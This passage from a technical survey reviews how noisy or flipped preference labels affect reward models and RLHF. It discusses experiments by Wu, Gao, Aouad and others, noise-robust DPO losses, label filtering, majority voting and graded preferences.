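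Coste and colleagues tested a much higher noise rate in language models. They fitted reward models to preferences on 46,000 prompts, with either no wrong labels or 25% flipped at random. They then optimised against these rewards by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 12,500 responses. To gauge uncertainty in the learned rewards, they trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The scores from the five models varied much more with noisy labels, and this variation grew about 2.5-fold as a policy learned to maximise the average score. With 25% noise and a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a KL penalty strong enough to reduce performance considerably.

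### How the loss grows with the noise rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the noise rate from 5% to 50% on summarisation and dialogue. They used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of responses from a model with 770 million parameters, then trained the smaller model by DPO. They measured how often the trained model's responses had a higher gold reward than the original model's.

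When the noise rate was below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% noise, but not with 50%.

The earlier formula for the number of labels needed to determine the true order of a pair explains much of this curve. The number quadruples between 30% and 40% noise, quadruples again by 45%, and becomes infinite at 50%. With a fixed dataset, the last few percentage points of noise before 50% therefore remove most of the remaining information.

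Gao and colleagues compared random flips with Bradley-Terry noise and with Gaussian noise added to each response's gold reward. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise mostly affect near ties, but to flip 40% of labels, Bradley-Terry noise has to be large enough to make wide gaps unreliable too. On the summaries, its scale had to rise from 0.9 at a 20% noise rate to 3.9 at 40%. The win rate also counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one, so we can't tell from it whether the mistakes under Bradley-Terry noise lose less utility.

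### Swapping labels in human data

Wu's study of choice blindness suggests that raters often fail to recognise their own labels. Wu also tested how reward models respond to corrupted labels. Wu randomly swapped between 0 and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, left the 8,552 test labels unchanged, and trained two types of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

The table shows the smaller model's loss of accuracy. At 50% its accuracy was at chance, so the total drop of 17.4 percentage points is its whole advantage over guessing. The last column assumes that 24.5% of the original labels were already wrong, as the 63% agreement rate implies under a constant flip probability. (Wu puts this at 10–15%, which would imply agreement of about 75–82%.)

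| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy, percentage points | Share of advantage over guessing lost | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% | 35% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% | 40% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% | 50% |

A reward model trained with 30% of the labels swapped ordered 20.4% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels, although its accuracy was only 4.5 points lower. Many of the changes were probably on near ties, where a different order has little effect on accuracy.

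The average margin, meaning the score of the preferred response minus that of the other, shrank much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that the smaller model's average margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's when 32.6% were. A good fit should produce some shrinkage. If the first response originally wins a share q of comparisons and we swap a share s of labels, its win rate becomes 1/2 + (1 − 2s)(q − 1/2). The fitted margin therefore halves at s = 25% for a near tie and at a lower swap rate for clearer pairs. The larger model's margins shrank more slowly than this, but Wu tested no swap rate between 30% and 50%, so the estimate of 32.6% is uncertain.

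Small margins can slow down reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward across the policy's responses. Halving every margin divides V by four and raises this lower bound by about 60%. However, developers commonly rescale rewards to a standard spread, which cancels a uniform shrinkage of the margins, and the scale of the reward has no effect on best-of-n selection.

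Wu's test of selection therefore measures damage to the ranking. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. Wu scored these selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting the best of 64 improved this score by 0.335 when the selecting model was also trained on the original labels, and by essentially nothing when half its labels had been swapped. Every reward model still scored its own selections higher as the number of candidates grew, as the calculation with ρ = 0 predicts.

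Swapping 50% of the labels makes every label random, so no learner could have done better. Accuracy also fell to chance, which a developer would have noticed. The damage is harder to detect when 10% or 20% of labels are swapped, where selection still helps but less than before.

A reward model trained on coin-flip labels (50% corruption) still scores responses, and in Wu's experiment those scores correlated somewhat with response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu compares this with a correlation of 0.16 for the original labels and concludes that reliance on length grows with corruption. But the 0.16 is an ordinary linear correlation, which rises to a peak of 0.29 at 30% corruption and then falls to 0.15 at 50%.

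Wu also swapped every label among the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins. This is harsher than any symmetric random utility noise, which can at worst make the labels on near ties random. If the better response wins 52.5% of comparisons before the swap, it wins 47.5% afterwards, so most labels favour the worse response.

In Wu's experiment, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the highest margins left most of it intact. A random utility model predicts the opposite. If utility gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect ranker matches 67.5% of the original Bradley-Terry labels. It matches about 65% after we swap the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and about 48% if we instead swap the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu's low-margin pairs must have carried more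 of the signal than the high-margin pairs, so the margins were probably a poor measure of how close the responses were.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), training on the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength made the reward model worse, and flipping their labels improved it. Those labels were apparently wrong more often than right. Symmetric noise would not produce that result if the pairs were near ties. Whether flipping the weakest preferences helps or harms seems to depend on how researchers measure strength.

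### How much reward can noisy comparisons buy?

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from optimisation that holds with or without label noise. They treat the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these responses relevant. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. The average gold reward can then exceed the starting policy's by at most

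σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first bound uses only the divergence. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. By a standard inequality, a policy at divergence K can then raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimising this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

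The second bound comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer learns nothing from the labels about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold however noisy the labels are, because even perfect labels could not produce a larger gain.

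Returns to data diminish quickly. With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling the 3.8σ bound would take about a trillion comparisons.

To show that a developer can reach a similar gain, Aouad and colleagues select about √(2M) responses and compare every pair of them once. They score each response by its share of wins, then choose the highest scorer among the relevant responses. Although each pair has only one noisy label, every response takes part in many comparisons, so independent errors average out. The resulting gain is at least

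c · σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}),

where c depends only on the noise scale β divided by σ. Noise therefore lowers the guaranteed gain without changing how it grows with M and K.

Label noise reduces the gain from even a single comparison. Using a label to choose between two random responses gains 0.56σ if the label is always right, 0.36σ if β = σ, and 0.22σ if β = 2σ. With more data, the loss relative to noise-free labels shrinks towards zero, but the proof guarantees this only for enormous datasets. The experiment's flip rate of 33.6% corresponds to β of about 1.5σ if rewards are normally distributed. At that noise level, the proof's upper bound on the loss falls below σ only after about 10³⁹ comparisons. The theorem establishes the shape of the law, but it can't explain why reward models trained on 300,000 comparisons already follow it.

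The good fit reported earlier for the smallest model with Bradley-Terry noise also held for a larger model and for a second optimisation method, which reweights responses instead of picking the best. But for the smallest model, a line in log M fitted the noisy results very slightly better than one in √(log M), so these experiments can't distinguish the two forms under noise. Both fitted far better than a line in M or √M.

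The theory also suggests that the divergence K should grow in step with log(pM), so 500 times as many comparisons would justify about 6.2 more nats. In this construction, optimising further neither raises nor lowers the gold reward, because the reward model's score for each response is its expected gold reward given all the labels. A response that won one comparison by luck therefore gets only a modest score. Ordinary reward models are not calibrated in this way, so optimising further can lower the gold reward.

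### Independence, data and optimisation pressure

Wu's results look far more pessimistic than those of Aouad and colleagues partly because the two studies count noise differently. Aouad and colleagues count every label that contradicts the gold reward, while Wu counts only the swaps added to human labels that already contain mistakes. By the estimate in the table above, Aouad and colleagues' 33.6% noise rate is roughly equivalent to Wu's 20% swap rate, at which the reward model kept 86% of its advantage over guessing. Wu found no gain when the labels carried no information, a case to which the scaling law does not apply.

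Other studies measure label noise on yet another scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels and 75.7% with "50%" random noise, meaning that half the labels were replaced with random ones, some of which would be right by chance. For labels with two possible values, this is equivalent to swapping 25% of them, and Wu's 50% swap is equivalent to replacing all of them with random labels.

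| Experiment | Was the added noise independent? | Comparisons | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | Yes, under 3% flipped | Up to 52,326, from 324 trajectories | A million steps of reinforcement learning |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes, 5–50% flipped | Four per prompt | DPO |
| Wu, random swaps | Yes, 10–50% swapped | 160,800 | Best of 64 |
| Wu, lowest margins | No, 30% swapped | 160,800 | None |
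| Aouad and colleagues | Yes, 33.6% flipped | 600 to 300,000 | Best of up to 8,192, stopped at the peak |

More data can compensate for independent noise as long as the labels still favour the better response. This fits the continued gains that Aouad and colleagues found as M grew. More data cannot correct Wu's targeted swap, where the labels consistently favour the wrong order. It also did not fix the robot policies of Tien and colleagues, whose additional comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour. With noisy labels, those policies even appeared to get worse as the dataset grew.

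The stopping point also matters. For each dataset size, Aouad and colleagues report the highest gold reward reached at any number of candidates, which they can find because they know the gold reward. A developer sees only the learned reward, which keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. Tien and colleagues trained their policies for a fixed number of steps, and the policies ended up far from the training data. The scaling law therefore describes what a developer could gain by stopping at the right time, and the robot experiments show what can happen without a rule for when to stop.

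Neither Wu nor Aouad and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Both selected from or reweighted responses that a fixed policy had already written, so the reward model only had to score responses that this policy could plausibly produce. Both papers list full policy training as future work, and Tien and colleagues' results suggest that it would be a harder test.

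## Which training methods deal with noisy labels, and what do they assume?

Most developers fit reward models to preference labels as if every label were correct. Other methods change the loss function, discard suspicious labels or collect more informative ones. Each suits some kinds of noise but can do harm with others.

### Ignoring the noise

In a random utility model with unlimited labels, a learner that can represent any ranking finds the true order without correcting for noise. Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring the noise is also close to the best possible strategy when labels are limited. Suppose the relative signal strength, which is 1 − 2p for a pair with flip probability p, exceeds κ on all but a share s of the pairs. A learner that minimises label error on n labels then has an expected ranking error of at most about

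s + (1/κ)·√(V/n),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where V again measures the flexibility of the function class. No learner can guarantee less than about s/2 + (1/κ)·√(1/n), because the labels on the weak pairs may contain no information, so it can only guess.

The upper bound requires a function class that contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, so it does not cover the reward model whose only input is length. It also applies only to learners that minimise label error directly, whereas developers minimise the logistic loss.

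"Nearly optimal" here refers to the worst case over all noise with the same signal strength, so a learner that knows more about the noise can do better. If the utility gaps have a bounded density, the theorem for smoothly varying signal strength gives a ranking error of order n^(−1/4) for n labels, so halving the error takes 16 times as many labels. Hsu and Mazumdar's sample sizes imply that four times as many are enough when utilities are linear, features are normally distributed and the link is known to be logistic.

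Large networks can also memorise wrong labels. When Zhu and colleagues trained a whole image network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, while the accuracy of a linear classifier on fixed features hardly changed. On photographs in 100 categories with human labelling errors, the linear classifier reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best specialised method. Its features came from a model pretrained on many other images, so part of that lead reflects better features rather than better handling of noise.

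Ignoring label noise may harm reward models more than early tests suggested. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and concluded that flipping made no difference to performance below a rate of 30–40%. But with 30% of the labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, and these percentages understate the loss because guessing is already right half the time. If the peak was 70%, keeping 90% of it means an accuracy of 63%, so the advantage over guessing falls from 20 percentage points to 13. This is a loss of about a third, not far from the quarter that Wu later found at the same flip rate.

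Shen and colleagues attribute the robustness to predictions moving towards 50% instead of reversing. When they flipped 30% of the labels in one dataset, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, meaning that predicted probabilities were closer to actual frequencies. The original reward model was probably overconfident, and the noise made its predictions less extreme.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for noise-ignorant training that stops after a limited number of steps, as fine-tuning usually does. In their model, a language model chooses between the same two responses to every prompt. The prompts for which the first response is better form one cluster in the language model's internal representation, and the remaining prompts form another. Let d be the dimension of that representation, γ a measure of how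 tightly each cluster concentrates, N the number of labels and ε the share of labels flipped at random. If the clusters are far enough apart and

ε ≤ 1/2 − C·((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N/N)

for some constant C, then with high probability the ranking error is at most a constant times

exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))).

With d = 512, the exponential is 0.47 for γ = 1/8 and about 10⁻¹⁵ for γ = 1. The flip rate affects only the number of labels the guarantee requires, not this bound. For loose clusters, that number grows like 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), so a flip rate of 40% requires 25 times as many labels as clean data.

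Im and Li extend the result to Bradley-Terry noise. But their model assumes tight, well-separated clusters, which contain almost no near ties. Bradley-Terry noise therefore acts almost like a constant flip rate, and the guarantee does not cover near ties, the pairs that make a ranking hard to learn.

Im and Li's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, support the idea that greater separation makes training more tolerant of flipped labels. The average representations of the two groups of prompts were 18.3 apart on questions about willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 apart on questions about removing safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate on the acausal trade questions. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training to decide whether a noise-robust method is necessary.

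### Correcting for a known flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each rater forms a preference as usual, but that a fixed share ε of the labels is then reversed, for example because raters click the wrong button. The method changes the loss so that the effect of these reversals cancels out on average.

Let d be the fitted gap between two responses. The ordinary logistic loss is ℓ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)) if the label favours the first response and ℓ(−d) if it favours the second. We want a corrected loss c whose average over the possible reversal equals the ordinary loss on the original label:

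(1 − ε)·c(d) + ε·c(−d) = ℓ(d)

(1 − ε)·c(−d) + ε·c(d) = ℓ(−d).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

c(d) = ((1 − ε)·ℓ(d) − ε·ℓ(−d))/(1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d, this simplifies to

c(d) = ℓ(d) − d·ε/(1 − 2ε).

A and B from the first section have a true gap of 1.0. If ε is 0.2, the reversals lower A's win rate from 73.1% to 63.9%, so the ordinary loss fits a gap of only 0.57. The corrected loss is lowest at the true gap, where it equals −0.02 for a label that favours A and 1.65 for one that favours B. If the rater originally preferred A, the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on the original label.

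The extra term adds a constant gradient of size ε/(1 − 2ε) that widens the fitted gap in favour of the recorded winner. Its size is 0.33 for ε = 0.2 and 2 for ε = 0.4. The ordinary loss has a gradient, with respect to the gap, that never exceeds 1 in size and shrinks as the gap widens. Because the extra gradient doesn't shrink, a flexible reward model that sees one label per pair can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening the gap. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, a developer would need regularisation or early stopping.

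Chowdhury and colleagues also discuss a conservative loss, (1 − ε)·ℓ(d) + ε·ℓ(−d), already used by other developers. It prevents extreme gaps but shrinks the fitted gap further, to 0.34 in the example. Another option is to model the probability of the recorded label as (1 − ε)·F(d) + ε·(1 − F(d)) and maximise the likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this loss is a biased estimate of the ordinary loss on the original labels. But with unlimited labels it is also lowest at the true gap, and it can't fall below −log(1 − ε), so it looks like the safer choice for a large network.

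No correction restores the information that the reversals destroy. In the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, a flip rate of ε increases the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same dependence that Im and Li find without a correction. A constant flip rate below one half does not change which response wins most often. The correction matters because reversals distort the sizes of the gaps between responses. Without it, reversing 20% of the labels shrinks a gap of 0.1 to 0.06 and a gap of 3.0 to 1.22. The wide gap loses a larger share of its size, which changes the ratios between gaps that a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on.

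Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, labelled each pair by the higher reward and then reversed 40% of the labels. A model trained with ordinary DPO wrote reviews with an average reward of 0.88. The average was 0.83 with the conservative loss and 0.99 with the corrected loss, as high as with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model and then a policy, the averages were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, in the same order. The test used exactly the kind of noise that the method assumes, and the 0.1 threshold had removed near ties.

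### Counting the same noise twice

The logistic loss already accounts for the label flips that Bradley-Terry predicts when it fits win rates. A constant flip rate ε adds further flips, which affect obvious comparisons as much as close ones and prevent any response from winning more than 1 − ε of its labels. A developer should therefore correct only for these additional flips.

The table shows the gap that each loss fits between A and B with unlimited labels. The true gap is 1.0.

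| Loss | Labels follow Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry labels with 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Conservative, ε = 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Corrected, ε = 0.2 | 2.04 | 1.00 |

Applying the correction to pure Bradley-Terry labels doubles the fitted gap, because the loss treats some of the rater's ordinary uncertainty as clicking errors. If ε is at least 26.9%, the flip probability of this pair, the corrected loss has no minimum and the fitted gap grows without limit.

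This mistake is easy to make because estimates of label noise usually include every disagreement. The earlier estimate of 24.5% for HH-RLHF surely includes some disagreement over near ties. If all of it came from near ties, a developer who set ε to 0.245 would triple the gap between A and B and double the gap between B and C. Pairs with an obvious answer give a better estimate of ε because Bradley-Terry predicts almost no flips on them, so most of the flips that do occur are extra reversals.

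Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, address a different problem, a preference model that is itself wrong. They train a more flexible model to predict preferences, then use its predictions on newly sampled pairs to reduce the random error in fitting a simpler reward model. According to their theory, this doesn't improve the fit in large samples if the simpler model is correct. If the simpler model is wrong, the method reduces random error but approaches the same fit as ordinary training, so it would still learn "longer is better" in the example where length is the only input.

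### Flip rates that vary between pairs

A constant flip rate is unrealistic if raters make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using a logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the language model and the gap between their fitted rewards. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded labels, as in the alternative above, but with this estimate in place of ε. It alternates between updating the language model and updating the flip estimates.

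Suppose the language model gives the recorded winner a 73.1% chance of being preferred. Ordinary DPO gives this label a gradient weight of 0.269. If the loss accounts for an estimated 20% chance that the label was flipped, the weight drops to 0.185. At 50% the weight is zero, and at 80% it is −0.33, so the update favours the recorded loser.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method, which estimates the probability that labels were flipped, recovers the same optimum as clean labels if those probabilities are correct. It is often impossible to tell from the labels alone whether they are correct. If A wins 36% of its comparisons with B, A's utility may be higher by 1.0 with 80% of the labels reversed, or B's may be higher by 1.0 with 20% reversed. The method therefore relies on what the language model learns early in training. On one dataset with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from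 98.6% to 85.0% when Xu and colleagues skipped the initial phase of training the flip estimates.

In their main tests, they first removed pairs with small score differences from UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from a language model. They then built a logistic model of label flips, like the one in their method, and flipped every label with a modeled flip probability of at least 80%. They adjusted the model to reach a chosen total number of flips. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters.

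| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Best rival method | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden | 10% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| HH Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

The large gains at 40% come from noise that is very favourable to the method. Whole groups of pairs have reversed labels, so training that ignores the noise fails even with unlimited data, but a simple rule identifies those groups. On UltraFeedback the method did better with 40% flipped than with 10%, perhaps because a larger group is easier to detect. The trained model's win rate against its starting point improved much less there, to 69.8% compared with 67.3% for the best rival. The method would have less to detect in noise from a random utility model, which never makes most labels on a pair wrong.

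Pan and colleagues drop suspicious labels instead of modelling their flip probabilities. They use optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the sets are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. The method has to match only a share of the data, roughly one minus the noise rate, so it leaves out the labels that conflict most with predictions for similar texts.

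They tested it on ratings of single responses, converting the ratings into "good" or "bad" labels and flipping some of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean squared error on clean labels fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, compared with 0.062 for the best competing method. Most of the improvement came from leaving labels out, since a version that did this without comparing the meaning of texts reached 0.062. A policy trained on the resulting reward model also scored slightly higher on a benchmark of harmful requests, at 0.745 instead of 0.727.

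The method assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more than wrong ones do, which is reasonable for careless mistakes. With Bradley-Terry labels on pairs, it could remove useful information. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, leaving out the 27 labels that fit worst keeps the order right but loses the size of the gap, because A now looks certain to win.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested a different label filter, RIME, on simulated robots. RIME flags labels that contradict the reward model's confident predictions. When the fitted gap between a pair is 3.0, a wrong label has a logistic loss of 3.05 and a correct one has a loss of 0.05, so the wrong label is easy to detect. When the gap is 0.1, the losses are 0.74 and 0.64, and no filter of this kind can reliably tell wrong labels from correct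 ones.

Li and colleagues flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or on particular kinds of pairs. The table shows the average final return (the total reward per episode) when 30% of the labels were flipped.

| Which labels they flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs with the closest predicted returns | 498 | 182 | 195 |

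Neither kind of targeted noise was consistently worse than random flips, and with five runs per setting the returns varied widely. At least one method with no protection against noise beat RIME in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, 63% of the Walker settings and 56% of the Quadruped settings.

Flipping every label on the closest pairs is harsher than Bradley-Terry noise, as is Wu's targeted swap. In a pole-balancing task, mistakes by an actual rater, a small vision-language model, did less harm than random ones. The model mislabelled 45.8% of comparisons, mostly between similar images, and the resulting policy scored −201, compared with −2,237 for the same share of random mistakes. Larger models made far fewer mistakes, but the policies trained on their labels did somewhat worse than those trained with random noise at the same rate.

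### Repeated labels

A developer can also collect several labels on each pair and keep the majority answer. The table shows the effect of taking the majority of five independent Bradley-Terry labels. The last column gives the share of the five labels' information about the size of the gap that remains if the developer keeps only the majority answer. (It compares Fisher information, which determines how precisely a learner that knows the noise can estimate the gap.)

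| Utility gap | Flip probability, one label | Flip probability, majority of five | Information about the gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 45.3% | 70% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 12.4% | 49% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.1% | 3% |

Voting removes most errors on clear pairs but few on near ties. It also treats a vote of three to two the same as a vote of five to zero, although the second suggests a larger gap. An ordinary logistic fit to the majority answers would put A ahead of B by 1.95 instead of 1.0. As the number of votes grows, the better option almost always wins, so the majority answers show only which option is better and not by how much.

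Cleaner labels can lead to worse choices if the reward model can't rank every pair correctly. In the example with length as the only input, a learner that minimises label error on single labels chooses "longer is better". If it trains instead on the majority of about 50 labels per pair, the labels on near ties become reliable enough that it switches to "shorter is better". Its ranking error halves, but it now loses 2.0 units of utility across the three prompts instead of 0.4.

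Keeping the vote shares avoids this. If four of five raters prefer A, the developer can train on a target of 80%, which has the same effect as including all five labels separately. Majority answers are better for test sets, where the aim is to check the order.

Repeated labels also use up budget that could go to labeling new pairs. Under Bradley-Terry with linear utilities, five labels on one pair contain no more information than one label on each of five pairs with the same utility gap, and the five pairs usually cover more features. Repeated labels are most useful for measuring the noise.

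### Graded preferences

Raters can also say how much better a response is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* models these grades in a way that fits random utility. It assumes that the rater perceives the true utility gap between the two responses plus logistic noise, and reports the grade whose range contains this noisy gap. Training learns the boundaries between grades together with the rewards, whereas earlier methods required developers to choose a margin or weight for each grade by hand.

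One very finely graded label would contain 1.3 times as much information about a gap of 0.1 as an ordinary label, and 7.4 times as much about a gap of 3. Grades help most with wide gaps, where ordinary labels almost always agree and majority voting discards nearly all the information. This calculation assumes that the boundaries between grades are known and are the same for all raters.

In one experiment, a reward model trained on graded labels made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Its errors were also 87% smaller on average, but that figure is hard to interpret because the two reward models may use different scales. The same version had the highest RewardBench average among methods that use the grades in three of six combinations of dataset and language model.

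The method tolerates raters who use the scale differently than the developer intended. When every grade was shifted by one level, average accuracy was between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Like response times, grades measure strength of preference directly, but they require no assumptions about reading speed.

### Dropping near ties

Developers often remove pairs that raters find hard to separate, and the effect depends on how they identify those pairs. Suppose two raters label each pair and the developer keeps only the pairs they agree on. Under Bradley-Terry, this filter squares the odds that a label prefers A to B, so the fitted gap between A and B doubles from 1.0 to 2.0. The gap between B and C also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2, so the ratio of the two gaps stays the same. The filter reduces the flip probability for A and B from 26.9% to 11.9%, but it discards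 39% of their comparisons and half of those between B and C.

Selecting pairs by how much their texts differ is less reliable, because two very different responses can be equally good. Shen and colleagues trained reward models only on pairs with clearly dissimilar responses and compared them with models trained on the same number of random pairs. Selecting pairs this way often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with 1 billion or more.

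Near ties can also contain information that no other pairs provide. In the earlier example with accuracy and detail, if the developer drops the near ties, every remaining pair trades one feature against the other. Those pairs determine only that the weight on accuracy minus the weight on detail should be 3.0. The smallest weights that satisfy this are 1.5 for accuracy and −1.5 for detail, and with them the reward model gives a higher score to the less detailed of two equally accurate responses.
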